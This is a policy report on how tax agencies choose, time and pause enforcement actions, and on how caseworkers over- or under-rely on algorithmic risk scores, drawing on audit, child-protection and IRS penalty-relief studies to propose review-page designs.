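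The IRS normally sends the first letter four to eight weeks after the person files, holds the refund and asks for documents within 30 days. Someone who never replies will get further notices for about six months and then lose the credit. More than 90 percent of the audited people lost the whole credit. In slightly more than half of the audits, they lost it because the letter never reached them or they did not reply. About a fifth to a quarter of the cases ended with the IRS allowing the credit or the taxpayer agreeing in writing that it should be denied. Self-employed people had an average income of about $14,000 and an average credit of about $4,200.

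In later years, the audited people were less likely to claim the credit and less likely to file a return at all. Some had probably been claiming money they weren't entitled to, but others may have been entitled to it and given up. Guyton and colleagues could not tell from the data who belonged to which group. They found that other taxpayers became more likely to claim the same children, which suggests that some families moved the claim to another relative.

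The IRS should at least try phoning someone before it withholds a credit worth almost a third of their income, even though these audits look like a great success when judged by money withheld. Nearly all of them save the government the whole credit.

The low cost of postal audits probably also helps to explain why the IRS audits low earners so often. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS audited the lowest earners in 2014 at a higher rate than any group except people earning nearly $1 million, although auditors found the largest average errors among the top tenth of earners. An agency that counts only its own costs will favour auditing the people who are cheapest to audit. If it also counted the taxpayer's hours, delayed refund and lost credit, it would shift some of those audits to higher earners.

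### Starting with help and escalating

Many tax agencies choose actions in a set order. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite named the theory behind this in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured a pyramid with advice and persuasion at the wide base and the harshest penalties at the narrow top. The agency starts at the base with almost everyone, moves up if the person keeps refusing to comply, and moves back down once they cooperate. Most people never face the harshest penalties, but knowing that these exist gives them a reason to accept the agency's help.

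In October 2025, New Zealand's Inland Revenue began phoning people who owed more than NZ$1,000 in overdue sales or employer tax, according to 1News' *Expect a call from Inland Revenue* (2025). Callers asked them to pay in full or set up instalments, and reminded those owing more than NZ$10,000 of the possible legal consequences. People who didn't respond might get a visit, and in some cases the department could take money from their bank accounts.

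The approach improves on a fixed score because the agency learns from each step. A taxpayer who rings back the same day and asks to pay in instalments gives the caseworker better information than a model could. A gentle start can also work better than an accusing one. Gillitzer and Sinning describe an earlier Australian study of businesses that had not filed on time, in which reminders had a larger effect if they expressed understanding and assured people that the tax office did not suspect them of dishonesty.

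The most serious objection is that agencies misread conduct. Someone in hospital and someone hiding money may both leave three letters unanswered, and both then move up the pyramid. Escalation can depend more on how much time has passed than on the person, and the timetable can be very short. In Bulgaria, a debtor typically gets one call, and if they don't pay or agree to pay within about a week, the case goes to a separate team that can use the courts.

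Critics also say that starting gently wastes time on people who cheat deliberately and gives them warning to move their assets. The Indonesian results support the more general point that a firm message can bring in more tax. Agencies can start with firmer action where they have good evidence of fraud, but a high risk score alone is not such evidence. It is also hard to base the response on a taxpayer's past conduct, because many taxpayers meet an auditor only once in their lives.

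Treating people differently because of their tone may also be unfair. If two people made the same mistake and the caseworker is easier on the polite one, the agency is rewarding people who are articulate or have an accountant. Caseworkers should therefore ignore tone and escalate in response to specific acts, such as submitting a false document or breaking an agreement the person could afford to keep. Before escalating, the caseworker should be able to write down that the person received the last message, was able to do what it asked, and chose not to. If any of these is unknown, the caseworker should next try another way of contacting the person. How far a caseworker may depart from the usual sequence is a matter of discretion.

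### Acting before the mistake, after it, or before the debt grows

When to act is a separate decision from what to do, because the same action can have different effects in March and in September. Aslett and colleagues advise agencies to prioritize influencing what taxpayers are doing now, because returns record decisions already made. For example, while someone is still filling in a return, the agency could tell them that their employer has reported a different wage. They can then correct their own mistake or explain the employer's, without an audit. The trial with students gives this advice some support, because its reminders went out before the deadline.

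A good argument for auditing soon after an error is that the taxpayer can still find the receipts and has had less time to repeat the mistake. If the audit starts after the next return is filed, the taxpayer may already owe tax for two years. The results for face-to-face audits fit this argument, but those for postal audits point the other way. Beer and colleagues could not explain why, and differences in the issues that early and late audits covered did not account for it. The IRS could find out by randomising the start dates of postal audits it already plans to carry out.

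For unpaid debts, the theory is ambiguous. In a model by Gillitzer and Sinning, a business pays on a given day if the trouble of paying is less than some threshold, and each day there is a chance that it forgets the debt. Waiting to send a reminder has three effects:

- The business has fewer days left in which paying is convenient, which makes payment by a given date less likely.
- More businesses have forgotten by then, so the reminder is useful to more of them.
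- The business may expect fewer reminders in future, which makes it riskier to put off paying.

Their trial tested which effect was stronger. Letters went out 12, 19 or 27 days after the deadline. After seven weeks, all three groups had paid at the same rate, but the groups that were sent earlier letters had paid sooner. Because the tax office charges 8 percent annual interest, it would have earned about AUS$4,200 more per group, net of postage, by waiting until the third week. Its staff preferred to write early because they reasonably expected taxpayers to resent an agency that let them forget in order to charge them more.

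This is good evidence about a fairly narrow question. The dates were only 15 days apart, the businesses had good records, and no letter went out in the first week and a half. The trial doesn't show when New Zealand should phone people whose debts are between six months and five years old. The control group also kept paying after the trial ended and had caught up after about 150 days, although by then the tax office was contacting them in the usual way. So part of the 24-point effect was payment that would have come later. Early payment is still worth having, particularly for a small business whose debt would otherwise grow, but an agency should not count all of it as new revenue.

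### When to wait

Illness, bereavement or a flood can make an otherwise sensible action harmful, but the risk of harm often falls with time. Suppose that A, from the earlier example, has a one in four chance of hardship because they have just come out of hospital. In three months the chance will be one in twenty, and enforcement will bring in $750 instead of $800. The net value of enforcing is −$220 today and $530 in three months, because waiting costs the agency $50 in lost payments but avoids $800 of expected harm.

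None of the trials described above tested such a pause, so its length is a matter of judgement. A caseworker could start with the time the person is expected to need to recover, then add some for catching up with everything else. After a flood or fire, the agency knows which postcodes are affected and can pause action for everyone there without making them ask. After a death, staff should check that no automatic letter is about to go out addressed to the dead person, and find out who is handling the estate before writing to the family about money.

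The caseworker also has to decide what the pause covers. Collection should stop, but refunds and benefits should continue. Interest, which is easy to overlook, adds about $82 to a $2,000 debt over six months at 8 percent a year. The agency should waive it if the law allows, or at least tell the taxpayer about it. A person who can pay something may prefer small instalments to a pause that ends with a larger bill. A pause while the agency considers a taxpayer's answer serves a different purpose and needs its own rules.

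Waiting can be risky. If someone is moving money abroad, three months may be enough to lose it. If a business is collecting sales tax from customers and not passing it on, the debt grows every month, and a pause may leave the owner worse off. The caseworker could then pause collection of the old debt while helping the business keep up with the new debt.

### Checks on the day

A taxpayer with several problems may hear from several teams. For example, the audit team might ask for receipts on Monday, the filing team might send a reminder on Wednesday and the collection team might phone on Friday. Each contact may be reasonable, but the person now has three deadlines and may not answer any of them. The estimated effects of separate contacts also can't simply be added together. The Australian tax office kept the businesses in its timing trial out of its other processes, so the 24 points measure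 the effect of one letter sent on its own. One caseworker should be able to see every planned contact, put the most urgent first and combine the rest. If a dispute over the return could cancel the debt, the audit question should come before the demand for payment.

The facts can also change between the decision and the action. In the same trial, the tax office had assigned 1,186 debts to the letter that went out after 27 days. Just before posting, it checked for payments, found that 418 of the debts had been paid, and sent only 768 letters. Without that check, more than a third of the letters would have been reminders about debts that were no longer owed. With a garnishee order, the same mistake would take money from people who owe nothing. So on the day of an adverse action, software should confirm that the debt is still unpaid and that no reply, payment plan or appeal has arrived since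 the caseworker's inquiry. If anything has changed, the case should go back to the caseworker.

Legal deadlines limit how long an agency can wait. In the United States, the IRS generally has three years after a return is filed to assess more tax, and ten years after the assessment to collect it. If a caseworker pauses a case near the end of either period, the agency may lose the tax. The agency should therefore show the deadline on the case file and start difficult cases early enough to allow a pause if, for example, the taxpayer falls ill.

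The taxpayer has deadlines too, and pausing the case may not extend them. After an audit by mail, the IRS sends a formal notice that gives the person 90 days to petition the Tax Court. If it sends the notice and then agrees to leave a grieving widow alone for three months, she may lose her right to appeal before the pause ends. The caseworker should hold the notice until the widow can deal with it or, if the agency's own deadline makes that impossible, phone her to explain the Tax Court deadline.

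## How caseworkers respond to algorithmic advice

Caseworkers often see a score or recommendation before choosing an action. They may follow it when it is wrong, follow it only for some kinds of people, or ignore it when it is right. Studies of child protection suggest that experienced staff catch many wrong scores if they have other information about the family. There is less evidence from tax work, and it is less encouraging.

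### Three ways to misuse a recommendation

Automation bias has two common explanations. People assume that a machine judges better than they do, and checking its answer takes effort, so they stop looking for evidence too soon. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker upholds a false flag despite a valid invoice in the file. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it.

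Selective adherence comes from a general habit of readily accepting information that fits our beliefs and looking for faults in information that doesn't. A caseworker who thinks café owners hide cash may accept a café's high score at once but double-check a dentist's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, suggest that an algorithm could make this worse by making a prejudice look objective or by letting officials feel less responsible for the decision.

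The opposite problem is under-use, or ignoring good advice. One cause is algorithm aversion. People who have seen a tool make mistakes tend to stop trusting it, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. People are also less willing to use a tool that they can't control or understand.

All three leave traces in case records, though each trace may have an innocent explanation.

| Problem | What the records may show | What else could explain it |
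|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Caseworkers uphold flags about as often when the taxpayer has sent good evidence as when they have sent none | The evidence was about a different part of the return |
| Selective adherence | Among cases with similar scores and evidence, caseworkers override more often for one group than another | The groups differ in ways that staff did not record |
| Under-use | Decisions barely vary with the score, and many of the flags that caseworkers override turn out to be right | Staff are weighing something the model does not predict, such as hardship |

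The override rate alone doesn't show whether caseworkers are overriding the right flags. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flags are correct and caseworkers override 100, a rate of 10 percent. If those 100 are the false flags, every decision is right. If they are correct flags instead, caseworkers have wrongly closed 100 cases and upheld all 100 false flags.

### Whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert

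Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three online experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between following the scores and following the evaluations.

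| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments were small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were clearly less likely to follow the algorithm's scores than the consultants' scores. In all three, most participants chose to dismiss the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether the scores came from the algorithm or the consultants.

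This is fairly good evidence that people don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to an expert's. It is weaker evidence against automation bias in everyday work, because participants had the contrary information right next to the score and made only one decision each. A tax caseworker may have to open a scanned letter to find such information. Researchers have documented automation bias among pilots and medical staff, who use reliable systems every day, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more as they get used to such tools.

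Participants may even have relied too little on the score, since most overrode it despite being told it was 95 percent accurate. The teachers were fictional, so nobody can check whether overriding it was right.

### Selective adherence and the Dutch benefits scandal

In the second and third experiments, the researchers also changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname for a random half of the participants, from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, a name common among people of Moroccan descent. They analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3 percent followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one.

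That result is suggestive but not strong, because it is statistically significant only if the test looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. The gap was 1 percentage point among people who thought the score came from an algorithm and nearly 7 points among those who thought it came from consultants. The difference between those gaps could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that algorithms make prejudice worse.

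Among the civil servants, the pattern reversed. They followed the low score 5.0 percent of the time for the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent for the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the likely reason is a scandal in the Dutch tax administration that had brought down the government a month earlier. The tax authority had used an algorithm that included nationality as a feature to flag childcare benefit claims as high-risk. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly those with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros.

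About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. The scandal may have made them more careful, or they may have given the answers they thought would look best, especially since the survey panel had links to the government. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the two kinds of advice about equally often.

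In the Dutch scandal, tax employees checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask families for more information. The country's data protection authority concluded that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The manual check clearly failed to protect the families, though this doesn't show how often officials agreed with a flag because of prejudice.

### A child-abuse hotline with wrong scores

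In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score summarised the records of everyone named in a report. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

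A technical fault made some scores wrong. For example, the system sometimes recorded a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

The workers caught many of the errors, particularly scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30 percent of the others. The investigators who visited the families accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the workers had apparently noticed real problems.

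Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The researchers found a clear difference only among the highest displayed scores. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, though some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, which the score did not take into account. They could also look up the original records, where the family's history was still correct, and had years of practice reading those records without a score. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. Showing the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records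 themselves.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and most of the errors in the scores were small. It's also hard to tell how much attention the workers paid to the scores. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 percent. But with the tool, they investigated these high-risk reports at about the same rate whatever score it showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. Perhaps the tool prompted workers to look harder at families' histories, and this mattered more than the score itself.

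### A randomised trial with better results

A newer experiment supports that explanation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. For a random set of households, with about half of the 4,681 children, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal into foster care. Using the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it in their notes at least 73 percent of the time.

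In later hospital records, children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, there would be roughly a 7 percent chance of a difference that large, so the result is promising but not certain. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also slightly lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was somewhat stronger.

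The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate within each range of scores. They did not investigate more families or give priority to high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the teams could see scores, compared with 6 percent when they could not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also tended to suffer less harm later if the team could see a score.

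The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. Teams that had a score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, which left more time for the current allegation. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. An agency that judged the tool by how often staff followed high scores would have concluded that it had no effect.

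The findings on race are much less certain. Without scores, teams were far more likely to investigate Black children at low predicted risk than other children at similar risk, and with scores this gap largely disappeared. But the sample included only 170 Black children. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between demographic groups, but that result came from a software error. The corrected estimates still show the gaps narrowing, but this could be due to chance.

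Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They used simulations for this comparison because the county could not legally let an algorithm decide.

### Whether the effects last

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a similar tool that another large county in the western United States introduced in December 2021. Because of a limitation in the county's software, only teams that met in the morning could see the score, so the researchers compared the morning teams' decisions with the afternoon teams'. Vaithianathan's research centre had built the tool used in the Colorado trial.

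The score had small effects. When it was available, the share of low-risk reports that teams investigated was about 4 to 5 percentage points lower, and the share for high-risk reports did not change consistently. The colour displayed with each score also seems to have influenced teams. They were more likely to investigate a report just above the line between orange and red than one just below it, although the two had almost the same predicted risk. Most of the other colour boundaries made no difference.

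Haim and Vaithianathan say that the effects faded over time, even as teams used the score more often. They suggest that staff may have learned from the tool, that staff may have got used to it and stopped acting on it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. Only the first explanation would mean that the tool had served its purpose.

The evidence that the effect fades is weak. The paper does not estimate the effect at different times. Its abstract also describes comparing how the morning and afternoon teams changed after the tool arrived, but its limitations section says that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Morning and afternoon reports also differed in ways that could have affected the results.

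Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the effects of algorithmic advice may fade over time. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in court decisions about releasing defendants before trial. Releases rose at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe. In the Colorado trial, the benefits were similar through the first three-quarters and absent in the last quarter, but researchers had less time to follow the children who joined late, so this may not have been a real decline.

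Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the scores predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did, and they argue that the teams should have relied on the scores more. This is weak evidence that the teams under-used the scores, because the model was built to predict removals, while the teams had to decide whether the current allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. The model did not use the allegation.

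The two newer studies found, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, that child-protection teams don't follow scores blindly, but it's still unclear from them whether officials follow advice selectively. In all three studies, the tool gave staff only a score or a label, so we can infer little from them about how staff would respond to a written summary from an AI agent like the one the IRS is piloting.

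### The IRS's Reasonable Cause Assistant

The IRS has used software to advise its own staff for many years. US law allows the agency to remove a penalty for filing or paying late if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause", such as a serious illness. The IRS built the Reasonable Cause Assistant to help staff decide these cases. Unlike a model that flags taxpayers by predicted risk, it applies written rules to people who have asked for relief.

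*Interim Guidance on Penalty Relief Advocacy, and Using the Reasonable Cause Assistant* (Olson, 2012) describes the Reasonable Cause Assistant, software that IRS employees had to use wherever it was available. Olson was then the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Employees chose a reason for penalty relief from a list, such as a fire or a death in the family, then answered questions and entered dates. The software usually concluded that the IRS should remove the penalty, keep it or ask for more information.

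An employee could "abort" a wrong conclusion but had to write an explanation, which a central office reviewed. Olson mentions no such requirement for accepting the software's conclusion. Because agreeing is less work, this could encourage automation bias even among staff who don't particularly trust the software.

In one of Olson's examples, a taxpayer with a clean record files late and should qualify for a first-time waiver, but the software denies it because the account shows penalties from two years earlier. Those penalties came from someone else who had filed a return under the taxpayer's Social Security number. The IRS did charge the penalties, so the account is accurate in that sense, and an employee would discover the mistake only by looking into why they were charged.

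The Taxpayer Advocate Service's annual report (2010) has a chapter on the IRS's "over-reliance" on the software. It blames this over-reliance for inaccurate penalty decisions and warns that automation could harm taxpayers by replacing judgement and discretion. TIGTA's *Penalty Abatement Procedures Should Be Applied Consistently to All Taxpayers* (2012) reports that the IRS did not always process requests for relief accurately. *What Does It Take To Get Reasonable Cause Around Here?* (Hamilton, 2016), a post on an accountant's blog, says that TIGTA's inspectors found the software inaccurate 89 percent of the time, but their published summary does not contain that figure.

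These findings don't show how much of the problem was automation bias. Employees could have accepted a wrong conclusion from the software, but they could also have chosen the wrong reason from the list or correctly applied a bad rule. To separate these causes, the IRS would need to know how often staff aborted the software's conclusions and how often they were right to do so. Olson's memo gives neither figure. Staff weren't reliable without the software either. In a report from the 1980s, GAO judged that about 26 percent of the reasonable-cause relief granted in six IRS districts was incorrect.

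One problem certainly came from the rules. The software checked whether a taxpayer qualified for the first-time waiver before assessing their reasons, and waivers accounted for 82 percent of the penalties it helped to remove in fiscal year 2009. Suppose someone files late because she is in hospital. The waiver cancels her penalty, but she can't use it again for three years. If she pays late the following year without a good excuse, she has to pay the penalty. If the IRS had removed the first penalty because of her illness, she would still have had the waiver. An employee is unlikely to question the software's conclusion in the first year, because it gives the taxpayer what she asked for.

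Relying on human decisions also left out people who never asked for relief. TIGTA estimated that, for the 2010 tax year, about 250,000 taxpayers with late-filing penalties and 1.2 million with late-payment penalties qualified for the waiver but did not get it. Checking three years of records is mechanical, so software can do it for everyone. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The National Taxpayer Advocate’s Perspective* describes a new automatic exemption that would do this. Staff granted first-time waivers to about 220,000 taxpayers in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas the exemption would have helped more than 1.5 million. But the IRS may apply the exemption before considering reasonable cause, which would repeat the old problem on a larger scale. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2018) warned about this eight years earlier.

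In a reply published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS also said that it is improving the Reasonable Cause Assistant. The changes draw on focus groups with attendees of the agency's 2024 tax forums and on a team that knows the situations taxpayers describe to staff.

### How far the child-protection results apply to tax

Child protection and tax cases differ most in how they start. In child protection, a teacher or doctor calls a hotline to report a concern, and the score adds information about the family's past. Staff therefore have two largely independent sources to compare. In tax, a case usually starts when the algorithm flags a taxpayer, and the caseworker may see little beyond the facts that raised the score. If those facts are wrong, the file may contain nothing that contradicts them. The closest equivalent to the hotline call is the taxpayer's reply, which comes later or not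 at all.

Tax caseworkers also see mainly flagged taxpayers, so they can catch scores that were too high but rarely ones that were too low. The Allegheny workers were much better at catching scores that were too low, so their overall success probably makes tax caseworkers look more reliable than they are.

Tax agencies also have far more cases than child-protection agencies. The IRS charged almost 46 million civil penalties in fiscal year 2023, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Civil Penalty Administration* (2024), while US child-protection agencies receive about four million reports a year. The Colorado teams, with about five people each, spent less than 15 minutes on most cases. Giving every IRS penalty 15 minutes with a team of that size would take more than 57 million hours of work a year. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure increases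 automation bias.

The consequences for staff also differ. A hotline worker who misses an abused child may contribute to a death that makes the news. When a tax caseworker upholds a false flag, the taxpayer loses money, perhaps money needed for rent, but the caseworker may never hear about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people defer less to automation when they have to answer for their decisions. A caseworker who has to justify closing a flagged case, but not pursuing it, has a reason to agree with the flag.

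Tax agencies may need to look for different problems in different teams. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias, or relying too much on algorithmic advice, comes from tasks with an answer that someone could in principle find, such as diagnosing a disease. Most evidence of algorithm aversion, or relying on it too little, comes from predicting how people will behave. An audit is more like a diagnosis, because the return is either right or wrong, while judging whether a debtor will pay is more like predicting behavior. If the pattern holds in tax, auditors would be more likely to accept a bad flag and debt collectors to ignore a good prediction. None of these studies tested that, but an agency could start by checking whether auditors' decisions change when taxpayers send good evidence, and whether collectors' decisions vary with the score at all.

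## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Auditors who accept bad flags and collectors who ignore good predictions need different corrections, but neither correction can work if officials have no time to read the file. Suppose an agency sends one official 3,000 cases to approve in a 7.5-hour day. The official has nine seconds for each, enough to read a name and a score. Spending four minutes on each case would take 200 hours, a day's work for about 27 officials.

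### What the agency can afford

| Time per case | Cases per official per day | Officials needed for 3,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3,000 | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 112 | 27 |
| 15 minutes | 30 | 100 |
| 20 minutes | 22 | 134 |

Four minutes is enough to review a short file with one disputed fact. Looking into a taxpayer's circumstances before an adverse action takes closer to 20 minutes, and few agencies could pay for that in every case.

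An agency with ten officials has 4,500 minutes a day. If it refuses to choose between cases, each of the 3,000 gets 90 seconds and nobody gets a proper review. It has three better options:

- **Flag fewer people.** If the agency raises the threshold until the model flags only 1,125 a day, each case gets four minutes. Some wrong returns will escape, but the flags it drops are the ones most likely to be false.
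- **Use milder actions.** Software could send 2,700 people a letter asking about the mismatch, which costs them little if the flag is false. The officials would then have 15 minutes for each of the other 300, who face a frozen refund or a garnishee order.
- **Review only where harm is likely.** This saves the most time, but the agency has to predict who will be harmed before anyone reads the file, and its vulnerability model will miss people who have never been in touch.

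The second option is usually the safest because the agency can sort cases by the severity of the action, which it knows, without having to guess how fragile each person is.

Researchers disagree about whether hurrying makes people defer more to a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effort of checking may matter too. Either way, nine seconds is too short for even a very sceptical official to open a letter.

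### The case page

Caseworkers will review a file better in four minutes if the software puts it on one page and reveals it in a fixed order. One father's daughter moved in with him last spring, and the model flagged his claim because of an old entry in the child support registry.

| Step | What the page shows or asks | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | The return, documents and letters, without the score | He claims a nine-year-old daughter. A school letter gives his address since April. |
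| 2. Provisional view | "What would you do on these facts, and why?" | "Release the refund. The school letter supports the claim." |
| 3. Reasons for the flag | The score, then each reason with its date and a link to the evidence | The registry lists the girl at her mother's address. The entry is two years old. |
| 4. Blind spots | What the model could not take into account | Any move since that entry, and the school letter, which came after the score |
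| 5. Recent contact | Calls, letters and complaints from the past 60 days, answered or not | He rang nine days ago about the refund. Nobody rang back. |
| 6. Actions | Every lawful action, including none, with nothing selected in advance | Close the case and release the refund, phone him, ask for another document, or open an audit |

The caseworker can change the provisional view after step 3, but the software should keep the original. If an AI agent has summarised the father's letters, the letters belong in step 1 and the summary in step 3, so that the caseworker bases the provisional view on the letters rather than on another machine's summary.

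### Judging before seeing the score

Designers call a step like the provisional view a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick, automatic answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

The evidence for forcing designs is fairly good but comes from other fields. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that these designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least when people make a single decision. It also describes a study in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly those who least enjoy effortful thinking. Debt collection also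 involves predicting what a person will do, so collectors may benefit less than auditors do.

Tax caseworkers also know that the model flagged everyone in the queue, so they may be suspicious before they see a score. The agency could mix in some unflagged returns, presented in the same format. Germany's tax offices already have to examine some returns at random, and a caseworker can read these without bothering the taxpayer.

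Committing to a view can also make people defend it. If a caseworker distrusts café owners and writes "probably hiding cash" in step 2, a low score in step 3 may not change their mind. Staff may also dislike the extra step. In earlier research described in the writing study, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that frustrated users most. So an agency should probably require a provisional view only for severe actions.

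The agency could first test the page on old cases with known answers. The design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) would suit this test. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public classified aircraft as friendly or enemy in ten scenarios. They gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then revise it. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence and whether the advice was right. The agency would count how many caseworkers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the score, and how many changed a wrong answer to a right one.

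### Explanations that a caseworker can check

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's predictions did not help people use them better. Many policies assume that such explanations will help reviewers catch more errors. In some studies, explanations increased trust in wrong advice, and in one they did so even though they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

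*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a newer experiment on parole decisions, found that explanations of the AI's fairness had little effect on how often participants agreed with it. They agreed 58.9 percent of the time without the explanations and 56.6 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 48 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also counted agreement with right and wrong advice together, so a lower rate of agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better review.

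Explanations do seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. Each reason in step 3 therefore needs a date and a link. A caseworker can compare "registry lists another address, entry two years old" with the school letter in seconds, but has no way to check "household features: 0.31".

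Prompting people to think about the explanation may help too. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

It's hard to know how far any of this applies to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. That is encouraging for tax agencies. But *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, concludes from decades of research that automation bias affects experts as much as novices.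 The survey can't settle the disagreement because the studies it compares differ in many ways besides expertise.

### Confidence figures

Showing people how confident the model is can help them decide when to trust it. *First Impressions* cites an experiment on house prices in which a confidence score brought people's trust closer to the model's actual reliability. Zerilli and colleagues report early evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about the relatively low accuracy of criminal risk tools counteracts some automation bias.

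Showing a figure is risky because people also believe figures that are wrong or irrelevant. In another experiment cited in *First Impressions*, the accuracy researchers stated for a model changed how much laypeople trusted it. A caseworker who reads "96 percent accurate" may check less carefully, even if most flags near this taxpayer's score are false. It is safer to show the error rate for similar scores. If the agency hasn't measured that rate, the page should show "not known" instead of a word like "high".

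### Reasons for agreeing as well as overriding

Agencies often require a written reason only from staff who depart from the recommendation, as the IRS did with its Reasonable Cause Assistant. This makes it easier to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

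Having to write up each override would give tax caseworkers with a daily quota a strong reason to agree with the algorithm. Suppose a caseworker has 112 cases in a day, overrides the algorithm in 20 of them, and spends six minutes writing up each override. The write-ups take two hours and cut reading time from four minutes a case to just under three. The caseworker could save those two hours by agreeing with the algorithm in every case.

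The agency should ask for one sentence either way. At 30 seconds a case, this takes 56 minutes a day, which the agency has to allow for in the quota. Staff may start pasting the same sentence into every file. To discourage this, the page could require them to name a document or fact, such as "school letter of 4 May". *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made predictions with advice from one or more AIs, used a similar check. Participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, to show that they had read its explanation.

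For severe actions, the page could include the question "Why might this flag be wrong?" Research described in the writing study found that this question significantly reduced overreliance compared with an ordinary explanation, but also annoyed people.

### Second readers and training

A second caseworker helps most if they don't know what the first decided. Suppose each caseworker misses 30 percent of false flags. If the second judges independently, both will miss only 9 percent. If the second accepts the first's decision half the time, both will miss about 20 percent. In practice two caseworkers are never fully independent, since the same misleading document can fool both.

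These figures are only an illustration, and the experiments above offer little evidence about human second readers. The EU's AI Act requires second readers in one setting, remote biometric identification (such as face recognition). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

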